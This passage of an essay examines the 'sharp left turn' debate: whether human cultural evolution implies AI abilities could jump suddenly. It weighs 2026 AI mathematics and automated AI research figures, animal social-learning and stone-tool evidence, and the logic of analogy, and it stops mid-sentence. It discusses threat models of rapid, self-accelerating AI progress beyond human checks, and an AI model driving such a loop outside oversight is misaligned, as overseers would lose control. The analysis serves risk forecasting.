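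The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these routes look very much like culture. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he compares AI systems that improve AI to humans working out how to train other humans, and AI systems that seek data to adults who prepare material for teaching children. He asks why research would not speed up by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies. Even if that took a few years, he would consider it sharp enough, because it would be very short compared with the decades of the information age or the centuries of industry.

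Part of this disagreement is about words, because a takeoff can be fast without being a sharp left turn in Soares's sense. A takeoff could be over in three years even if abilities grew one field at a time and developers had a chance to test each new model.

### Mowshowitz's objection and Pope's answer

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out almost all reasoning from past cases, because few historical events share their exact mechanism with AI. He adds that sceptics do not apply it to the comparisons they like. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely think a sudden jump in AI less likely, so the jump that did happen must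 make one more likely.

Pope replied in a comment below Mowshowitz's essay, putting the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Soares in effect believes that some general feature of learning systems produces sharp turns, and that humans would almost certainly not have had one without it, which would make the human case strong evidence for that feature. Pope believes that humans would almost certainly have had a sharp turn even without such a feature, because of the bottleneck. If he is right, the human case is no evidence either way.

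Some numbers help to show who is right. Take someone who starts out 50% confident in the general feature and thinks it would have guaranteed a human jump. Without it, a jump would have happened only if Pope's bottleneck is the right explanation, which this person thinks 80% likely. After learning that humans did have a jump, their confidence in the general feature should be

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

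That is more than 50%, as Mowshowitz says it must be, but only slightly. If they gave Pope's explanation a 10% chance, the answer would be 91%. So evolution remains evidence for anyone who is less than certain of Pope's explanation, and its strength depends almost entirely on how likely they think that explanation is.

Pope also denies that his standard is unusual, since most pairs of facts support no useful inference. For example, he can't learn anything about North Korea's nuclear weapons from the dust on his pillow. That example is too easy, because nobody thought the two had a common cause, whereas evolution and gradient descent are both searches that produce learners. A better example in the same comment shows how one principle can lead to opposite forecasts when circumstances differ. In both evolution and AI, a stronger optimizer that runs for longer makes more progress. This predicts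 that existing trends in AI will continue, but it predicts a sharp jump in human evolution, where culture suddenly made use of about a billion times more optimization.

His standard would also exclude fewer cases than Mowshowitz fears. It applies only where we know the whole cause of an event and know that it is absent from the new case, and historians seldom know both.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

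Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks he left out most of what makes culture powerful. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay from January of that year, lists three ingredients of scientific progress:

1. *Generation and transmission.* People come up with ideas and pass them on.
2. *Selection.* They keep the ideas that are true or useful and drop the others.
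3. *Open-ended accumulation.* New ideas build on the ones that survived, without limit.

Byrnes reads Pope's argument as covering only the first of the three ingredients, the transmission of ideas. Humans transmit ideas at a high rate and other animals at a very low one, and language models already do so at a high rate, like humans. An AI with only this ingredient can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, as long as people do the selecting. With all three, it could go "arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge".

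Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They get no new data, yet they come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, similarly taught itself chess by playing against itself. This worked because the rules of chess always determine who won. In mathematics, software such as Lean can provide a similar check by verifying every step of a formal proof. But people developed mathematics for centuries without such software. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with practice. People also use it in law, military strategy and business, where no program can check the answer.

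For this reason Byrnes rejects an idea he finds in Pope's second route, that experimental data is the main limit on what an AI can discover. In any science, some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

Byrnes's account also answers Vinding's point that humans have already taken the step from no cumulative technology to some, which nobody can take again. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who made humans 100,000 years ago and returns today to find them transformed. He is confident that she would be even more shocked after another 100,000 years, because the three ingredients keep working after the first step.

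Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have all three "to any significant degree". He saw the main gap between the second and the third. A person who notices a mistaken belief can correct it permanently, and textbooks eventually drop refuted ideas. A language model might notice a mistake, but the correction lasted only for that conversation unless developers worked it into later training. He added that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own.

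The statement was fair at the time. Language models did not reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, until that July.

### What AI proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, which might come from a lucky search. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns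 the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, was also proved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

These results clearly involve the first ingredient. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The model had applied published human ideas to problems where nobody else had used them.

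There is also good evidence of selection. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Although the rest did not, Leech and colleagues counted only 3 withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first few days. So the model, or the process around it, could usually separate good arguments from bad ones even without a formal proof. It is hard to know how much of this selection the model did itself, because OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten problems.

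Selection is also easiest to train in mathematics, because a program can check so much of the work. It has developed more slowly in other fields. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. METR later found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which also suggests slower progress outside mathematics.

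### AI's share of AI research

Pope's first route to a fast takeoff is progress in AI research, which can accumulate because each model can help build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this research AI does. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put the August figure in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

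The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a smooth improvement in ability rather than a sudden turn, because a model slightly too weak to lead a project leads none, while a slightly stronger one may lead many. Results on the test of research judgement, which has no such threshold, changed by 13 percentage points in five months.

The effect on the speed of research was smaller still. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

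Faster researchers speed up AI progress by a smaller factor than their own speedup, partly because experiments still take computing time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster for overall progress to double. This weakens the feedback loop, which is one reason to expect progress to accelerate over months or years. The loop is also incomplete. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people.

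### Learning that lasts

The third ingredient is still the weakest. People learn continually, and what they work out one day changes how they think the next. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. OpenAI describes one agent answering one prompt, using an average of about three hours of computing per result, which suggests that its model carried nothing over from one problem to the next.

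Its results do accumulate outside the model, in papers that people and other models can read. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them for all sorts of further work, and he notes that people could also leave this task to AI. Developers can also train the next model on such papers. This process is much closer to human culture than to how a single human learns.

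In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he still expected a different kind of AI, closer to the brain, to overtake language models. He thought language models got their abilities mainly from imitating people, and performed worse the further they got from their training data. The proofs from that autumn are strong evidence against this view in mathematics, since an open problem has no published solution to imitate. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can build up expertise over months, as a person does in a new job.

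Pope's argument also has a gap. He found no bottleneck in training, but there may be one when models are in use. Because its parameters are fixed, a model may reason for hours and then lose most of what it worked out when the session ends, much as an animal's learning disappears at its death. If someone found an efficient way to make that learning last, AI might jump ahead for the same reason that Pope thinks humans did. Nobody knows how large the jump would be. Many sessions cover things the model already knows, and developers already preserve some of what models work out by training them on their own successful attempts.

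### Suddenly or by degrees

The change felt instantaneous to many mathematicians. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought one of OpenAI's results was "complete science fiction". Only a few years earlier, djbinder recalls, people were mocking language models because they could not reliably multiply.

The measurements show AI abilities rising steeply, but in many steps. In March 2024, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's best model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR's figure for November 2026, up to 27 hours, is about 400 times longer, though it comes from a different set of tasks, and a long series of models came in between. One of the larger jumps between releases came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts that model well ahead of the earlier trend, but adds that the jump may be temporary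 if it came from building a larger model. Eight months of progress is a lot for one release, but very little compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

AI gradually acquired the ability to make discoveries over less than two years, starting in fields where a program can check the answer. This is close to what Byrnes expected. He bet that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and guessed that it might take a couple of years. It also fits Pope's view that abilities spread as training widens.

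AI progress so far fits Soares's prediction less well, since no single system has mastered science in one leap. He wrote in 2022 that seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he did not say which thresholds. He also expected little further warning, and so conceded that people who doubted his model would probably keep doubting it until it was too late. He called this property of the model "inconvenient".

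## What is known about how human culture took off

Pope's argument assumes that human culture took off once people could pass on much of what they learned. Biologists and archaeologists have to judge whether it did from stone tools, bones and the behaviour of living animals. They are trying to explain cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique passed on and improved over generations until no individual could invent it alone.

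### Five explanations and the pace each predicts

*Better transmission.* If humans simply became better at passing on what they had learned, the effect could have been dramatic without a sudden change in anyone's brain. Suppose each generation keeps a share *r* of the skills it inherits and adds one of its own. The number of skills then settles at

1 / (1 − *r*)

The total is 2 skills if a generation keeps half of them, 10 if it keeps 90%, and 100 if it keeps 99%. A slow improvement in teaching would have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones.

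The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposes a different turning point, a threshold in how well ideas spread, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope. Epidemiologists write *R* for the number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows only if *R* is above 1. Kulveit applies this to ideas and habits. If 1,000 people practise a technique and each passes it on to 0.9 others on average, about 120 people practise it after 20 rounds. If each passes it on to 1.1 others, about 6,700 do. Above the threshold, ideas can vary, compete and spread much as genes do, and this new kind of evolution can produce things like the use of fire or trade. It could start abruptly, because a tiny change can push *R* past 1.

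*Fire and diet.* *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews a third explanation, in which a richer diet allowed early humans to manage with a shorter gut. This freed energy for a larger brain, which made them better at finding rich food. Guts seem to have shrunk about 2 million years ago. This feedback between diet and brain size can go no faster than bodies evolve, so the explanation predicts change over hundreds of thousands of years. Cooking would have helped, but the earliest convincing evidence of it is only about 780,000 years old.

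Kulveit compares language to a modem. A telephone wire carries far more information with a modem at each end, although the wire is the same. Culture could have changed quickly if language depended on one new ability, such as combining symbols by rules, but would have changed slowly if language grew out of gestures and simple calls.

*Cooperation and group size.* *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* starts with early humans whose culture was like that of chimpanzees, and attributes the later difference to the human ability to pursue goals together and give one another reasons. Group size also matters, because a larger group has more potential inventors and is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. If better tools also feed more people, culture grows slowly at first and then keeps accelerating. It can also decline when groups shrink.

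More than one of these explanations may be right, since each change could have contributed to the others. A better diet might have supported a brain capable of language, and language could have made teaching easier and hunting more productive.

### Kulveit's objections to the bottleneck

Kulveit calls Pope's account, in which what an animal learned was lost when it died, something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes. The young imitate their parents, inherit their gut microbes, respond to hormones in the womb and grow up in surroundings their ancestors altered, such as a pond behind a beaver dam. Kulveit asks why evolution had not already exploited these channels if passing on more learning had been so valuable.

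The commenter jacob_cannell answers that without symbolic language, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. That seems right for most of them. For example, a beaver that inherits a dam gets the pond but isn't taught how to build a better dam. Imitation is the exception, because it can transmit a skill.

Kulveit infers that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for copying behaviour from the share of their neurons that are *mirror neurons*. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it, and they make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex.

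Studies of monkeys give this inference little support. Gross (2006), in *Evolution of Neonatal Imitation*, reports that rhesus monkeys have mirror neurons, although researchers generally believed that monkeys do not learn by imitation. Voelkl and Huber (2007), in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, found that marmosets did copy a trained animal's peculiar way of opening a box, but described earlier evidence for imitation in non-human primates as weak. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques*, a 2012 study of vervet monkeys, suggests that mirror neurons might support such copying. It also notes that many of these neurons respond to a goal whether a hand or a mouth achieves it, so they carry little information about technique. A 2024 review, *Why did humans surpass all other primates?*, accepts that mirror neurons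 may have helped children imitate speech, but says "they are not enough". The number of mirror neurons a monkey has is therefore a poor measure of how much it can learn from others.

Kulveit's other, stronger objection is that modern children's extraordinary ability to absorb what adults know may be a result of human culture rather than its cause. Some ten thousand generations of people have lived in a world shaped by culture, and natural selection may have made their children better at learning because there was already so much to learn. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but nobody thinks domestication began because their ancestors were unusually docile wolves. People bred them to be docile afterwards.

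Culture has clearly changed human genes in some cases. Many adults can digest milk, unusually for mammals, because their ancestors kept herds. Cause and effect are much harder to tell apart for older traits. Key gives the example of a small projection on a hand bone that stabilizes the palm when someone uses a heavy tool. The oldest known projection is 1.42 million years old, and the first large handaxes are about 1.8 million years old. The projection may have made handaxes possible, or using handaxes may have favoured people who had it. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and finds it throughout the evidence on early humans.

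### What other animals learn from one another

In the best-known comparison of apes and children, from 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about objects, such as judging quantities, but much better at learning from a demonstration. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, by the anthropologist Eli Elster, quotes Tomasello's conclusion that humans "have a special kind of smarts" rather than being smarter in general.

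The comparison favoured the children somewhat, because the demonstrators were human. It also tested present-day children, so it can't show whether their skill at social learning was a cause or a result of human culture.

For years, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented themselves. Under the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, apes don't copy techniques at all. A chimpanzee that sees another crack nuts may pay more attention to nuts and stones, but it then reinvents the method on its own. Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals are limited to techniques they could invent themselves.

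Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a kind of vending machine in each enclosure. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, put the ball into a hole and let the drawer close. About 75 balls were lying around. In three months of trying, no chimpanzee succeeded, and keepers found no balls inside the machines during the next eight months either.

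The researchers then trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. Over the following two months, they let the others watch these females in 39 two-hour sessions per group. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the skill, all of whom had seen it performed successfully at least nine times. Statistical analysis confirmed that chimpanzees that had watched more successes tended to learn sooner. The researchers leave open whether the chimpanzees learned the sequence of movements or only that the ball and the drawer mattered.

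Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a box with sugar solution under a lid. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, and then push a red tab that turned the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The bees trained as demonstrators learned to push the blue tab only because the researchers temporarily put a reward under it. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to about 13 hours, and five learned to open the box.

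The five bees that learned the trick all had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. A bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator would have ended up squeezing too, so it could have learned the movement without real imitation. The result still shows that a bee can learn from another bee something it apparently can't discover alone.

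Wild bumblebees do not seem to have cumulative culture. Their colonies usually last only one season, and the young queens that survive have little chance to learn from experienced foragers, a limit close to Pope's bottleneck. But chimpanzees live alongside their young for decades and have still accumulated very little culture by human standards. Being able to learn what one could not invent, and having the chance to pass it on, are apparently not enough to produce culture on a human scale.

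Some animal traditions improve over time. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that did not migrate when people first moved them to new areas. Over decades and generations, the sheep began to migrate, traveled farther, and became better at reaching high pastures when the grass was at its best. But a tradition can also last a very long time without developing into much else, as with chimpanzees, which have cracked nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years.

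Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such cases that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. After considering seven other possible differences, they single out open-endedness, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the kinds of things human culture can include. Elster illustrates the idea with an imagined group of chimpanzees that gradually find better stones for cracking nuts, until they reach the limit of what a hand-held stone can do. A human can tie the stone to a stick, and once people have invented the handle, they can also use it for axes, spears and paintbrushes.

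Open-endedness describes well how human culture differs from that of other animals, but does not yet explain the difference. Elster writes that researchers have not worked out how to measure open-endedness or what produces it. If Morgan and Feldman are right, though, Pope's account is incomplete, because animals that passed on more of what they learned might only have become better at cracking nuts.

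### Dating cumulative culture from stone tools

Stone tools survive for millions of years, and an experienced toolmaker can often reconstruct how someone made them. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used this to estimate when our ancestors came to depend on cumulative culture. They counted the distinct steps in each method of toolmaking. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools that don't require cumulative culture, including those of chimpanzees, those made by inexperienced people in experiments and stones that experimenters had flaked at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

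| Period | Steps in making a tool | Compared with tools that need no cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping, sometimes slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Often far above |

One added step is preparing the edge of a stone before striking it, so that the flake comes off as intended. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) points out that this step lengthens the procedure and also requires the toolmaker to complete one task inside another.

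Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. The true date could be considerably earlier. The inexperienced people in the experiments had modern brains, so what they can work out in an afternoon may have been beyond any *Australopithecus*. Early humans may also have had complicated techniques for working wood, hide or plants, materials that rarely survive.

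Other evidence for an early start is weaker than it looks. Some researchers have inferred that early toolmakers must have learned by copying, because making stone tools was dangerous and took time and material. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) examines each of these costs and finds the inference weak. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. They take this as evidence of a single tradition lasting until about 1.8 million years ago. But the record would also have no long gaps if individuals could reinvent these simple tools whenever they needed them.

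If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, that is a problem for any explanation that depends on something special about *Homo sapiens*, a species only about half that old. Cumulative culture may even have begun before our ancestors split from the Neanderthals. In that case both lineages inherited it, but only ours went on to build cities.

### How gradual the record looks

The broadest recent study, Colagè and d'Errico's *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), lists 103 practices that first appear in the Palaeolithic or soon after, from stone hammers to burial, poison and number symbols. Colagè and d'Errico judged the simplest kind of teaching that would have kept each practice going, and asked specialists to check their scores. Early practices needed little more than watching someone at close range. Those from about 2 million to 400,000 years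 ago typically required an expert to slow down or exaggerate the movements for a learner. By about 300,000 years ago, the typical requirement was demonstration combined with explanation. Colagè and d'Errico found "no abrupt change" at any time, and think the pattern rules out a single biological change as the origin of the modern mind.

Sorting their 103 practices by date shows how the pace of invention changed:

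| Period | New practices | New practices per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 22 | 5.5 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 years ago | 11 | 11 |
| Last 100,000 years | 52 | 52 |

The rate rises about eightfold, then twofold, then almost fivefold, which is a strong acceleration with no single starting point. The exact figures depend on how finely one divides the list, which counts eleven kinds of art, all from the last 110,000 years, but only a handful of very old stone techniques. Colagè and d'Errico found no sign that poor preservation explains the order in which practices appear, though their test could not include practices that left no trace. Their scores for teaching are not fully independent of an object's complexity, because a more complicated object nearly always seems to require more explanation.

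A record this sparse could also miss a sudden change. Before 600,000 years ago, the list has one new practice every 150,000 years on average. If some group had crossed Kulveit's threshold and transformed its way of life within 5,000 years, archaeologists might see only that a few new tools appeared at roughly the same time. But the record does contradict the idea that one event quickly produced most of human culture.

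Later history supports the same conclusion. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, long after people had spread across most of it. If a mutation or a lucky invention had caused this, it would have had to occur separately in each place. More likely, people had long been capable of farming and started when conditions changed, for example when the climate became warmer and more stable at the end of the last ice age.

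The largest gap in this account is when language began. Key considers it possible that people needed language to make the first handaxes, about 1.8 million years ago, but also notes that Paige and Perreault's result points to a much later origin for complex language. Colagè and d'Errico place the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates differ by more than 1.5 million years, and speech leaves no fossils. Until someone narrows the range, language could have either started cumulative culture or resulted from it.

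## What can be inferred when the origin of an ability is unknown

Pope's main claim in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, forecasters have no reason to cite evolution.

In his 2023 reply, Kulveit denies the first condition. The evidence about early culture supports him, since researchers can't even date the start of language to within a million years. He concludes that we know too little to rule out a comparison with evolution that suggests sudden jumps in AI.

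He illustrates this with a fantasy in which a particular string of 128 bits, about as much information as sixteen typed characters, is a magic spell that gives any early human who repeats it exactly a 50% gain in fitness. People might have been able to pass on much longer messages for a million years, and nothing would have happened until someone found this one. Then it would have spread quickly. If one person in 10,000 knew the spell and taught it to their children, half the population would know it after about 23 generations, or less than 600 years.

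In Pope's account, early humans were held back by how little they could pass on. In the fantasy, people could always pass on enough and lacked only the message. If human history was like that, an AI might also have all the capacity it needs and lack only one idea. Looking for bottlenecks in its training would then give no warning.

### What Kulveit's reply establishes

You can't infer from a conditional what happens when its condition is false. If the bakery is closed, you can't buy bread there, but if it is open, it may still have no bread. Similarly, Kulveit's denial removes Pope's reason for ignoring evolution, but it isn't a reason to forecast a jump.

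Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, and thinks that a poorly understood past gives us few clear insights about AI. But he adds that if something like the rise of culture can happen to AI, this points towards sudden change. That is a positive claim, so it needs its own support. He argues that cultural evolution found several large advantages, such as fire and trade, in fairly quick succession. The archaeological record only weakly supports this, because it shows a long acceleration with no single starting point.

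A hypothesis is consistent with what we know if we can't rule it out, but what we know supports it only if it makes the hypothesis more likely. The story of the spell shows only consistency. We could just as easily imagine a world with a thousand weak spells that people discover one at a time, where progress would be gradual. One reader wrote that "the ability to write fiction in a world does not demonstrate its plausibility" in the comments on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, making a similar objection to a different imaginary history.

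Pope could still reach his conclusion without knowing the true mechanism if he knew that none of the candidates applies to AI. Some clearly don't. Cooking food can't give an AI a larger brain, language models already have language, and a developer who copies a network's parameters copies everything it has learned. Kulveit's threshold, above which ideas spread and evolve by themselves, is harder to dismiss because AI agents can pass techniques to one another, and it is unclear what would happen if those techniques began to spread and improve without human help. The list of candidates may also be incomplete.

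Mowshowitz accepted part of Pope's logic in the same comments. He agreed that if the human jump was bound to happen for reasons we already know, people should discuss those reasons instead of citing the jump. Their disagreement on this point was mainly about how much anyone knows. Mowshowitz thought that for most people the reasons are far from obvious until they look at what happened.

### The connection an analogy needs

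According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for arguing by analogy. Counting similarities doesn't work, and shared logical structure isn't enough either. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

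In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed looking at the connections *within* the source of an analogy. Reid's argument for life on other planets, for example, needs some reason to think that the features those planets share with the Earth help to cause life here. Causal connections are still central to Gentner's account of Hesse's work in *Analogy* (2025).

The philosopher Paul Bartha later loosened Hesse's requirement to allow other connections, such as strong correlations. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton summarizes Bartha's theory as two principles. *Prior association* requires an explicit connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. *Potential for generalization* requires that there be no compelling reason why this connection could not hold in the target.

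| | Human evolution (source) | AI development (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | A search process produced learners | A search process produces learners |
| Connection between this and a jump | Unknown | Unknown |
| Further feature | Abilities jumped | Abilities will jump? |

Kulveit's denial leaves the middle row of the table empty. The argument then fails Bartha's first test, and nobody can properly apply the second, because we can't check whether an unknown connection carries over to AI. Pope reports that people who hear his objection often try to save the analogy by comparing evolution to programmers instead of gradient descent. That changes the top row, but the middle row is still empty.

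Even a known connection can mislead. Air carries sound and water carries ocean waves, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light, which is also a wave, must have a medium too. They called it the ether, but the idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. Others noticed that heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and concluded that the total amount of heat never changes. James Joule and others later showed that heat can turn into work. Norton points out that both arguments looked strong until people discovered further facts.

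Norton concludes that analogies get their strength from facts, not from their form. His best example is Galileo, who in 1610 saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew and merged with the lit area. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks before the plains below, so Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains, and calculated that the highest was about four miles tall. This inference rests on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on both bodies. Norton remarks that a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room would have served as well as the Earth. Other areas of the Moon look like seas, but an argument of the same form would lead to the false conclusion that they contain water.

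Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal scheme exists, but thinks that general criteria still have a role alongside facts. This disagreement hardly matters for the human jump, because Bartha's criteria require a known connection and Norton requires a known fact, and at present we have neither.

The same approach clarifies a disagreement over Pope's parable of the carmaker EVO-Inc., which used landmines as hubcaps. Mowshowitz objects that if a company had dominated the car market with such a design, we would have learned something about whether to trust companies. He is right, because whatever makes one company reckless may affect others. But evolution isn't a company, so to draw a similar lesson from it, Mowshowitz would have to name something that evolution and AI developers share.

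### What remains of the analogy

Hesse's requirement that the connection be causal may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, and their tails curved into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and it did.

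Franklin and Schaumann could observe their source as often as they liked, and they could test the conclusion, as Franklin proposed when he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Conclusions about the human jump can't be tested in the same way, because it happened once and nobody can repeat it.

An existence proof holds even when nobody knows how the ability arose or works. Pope himself relies on one when he argues that learning systems can need far less data than GPT-4 did, since human brains do. Human history likewise proves that a learning species can become vastly more powerful in a short time by evolutionary standards, but it leaves open how likely AI is to do the same.

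An analogy can also make an idea worth investigating. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes this modest kind of plausibility from probability. Charles Darwin thought the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and went on to test the idea against a large number of facts.

The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because it concluded so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about what life requires. Both reactions make sense for AI, depending on the kind of claim someone is making. Human evolution is a good enough reason to study whether AI might jump ahead, but a poor reason to put a high probability on it.

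### When a lack of evidence counts

Someone might treat the gap in our knowledge as evidence. They might argue that AI will jump too, because nobody has shown that the cause of the human jump is absent from AI. Someone else could reply that AI won't, because nobody has shown that the cause is present. Both are arguments from ignorance, which treat a lack of knowledge about a claim as evidence for or against it. Either side can use the same gap equally well, so it doesn't favour either conclusion.

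But some arguments of this kind are reasonable. If a railway timetable shows no stop at a village, passengers rightly conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a complete timetable would list the stop. The logician Douglas Walton explained the difference by a hidden premise that if the claim were true, we would know it by now. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how thoroughly people have looked for evidence of the claim.

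Probability theory makes this precise. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's wrist is broken, and the X-ray shows no break. If X-rays reveal 90% of such breaks and never show one that isn't there, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If they reveal only 10%, it falls to about 47%, so the clear picture has told the doctor almost nothing.

The archaeological record is too sparse to show every sudden change, so finding none there is only weak evidence that none happened. AI is much easier to observe. Developers test each new model on many tasks, so people would have noticed if one had leapt from far below human ability to far above it. The absence of such a leap is therefore evidence about the systems built so far. How strongly it bears on later systems depends on whether a leap would give early signs, and Soares expects few.

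### Equal chances for unknown causes

Another way to make a forecast from ignorance is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when we have no reason to prefer any of them. It works well for dice because their faces are so alike that we have good reason to treat them equally. Without such a reason, the probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities.

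The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose all we know is that each edge is between 0 and 1 metre long. How likely is the next cube to have an edge shorter than half a metre? If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could just as well say that the factory makes cubes with volumes between 0 and 1 cubic metre. A half-metre cube has a volume of

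½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

so if we treat all volumes as equally likely, the answer is 1/8. Both descriptions fit everything we know about the factory, and indifference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The probability someone gives to an explanation of the origins of human culture can also depend on how they divide up the alternatives. Suppose they consider five explanations (better transmission, a threshold in the spread of ideas, diet, language, and cooperation in larger groups) and give each a probability of 20%. If they then count cooperation and group size separately and give all six explanations equal probabilities, each gets about 17%. The probability of the dietary explanation has fallen, although they have learned nothing about diet. Carter's attempt to begin without assumptions about how long intelligence takes to evolve had a similar weakness.

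### Counting the possible goals of an AI

The same problem lies behind a dispute about what AI systems will want. A simple *counting argument* about their goals runs like this:

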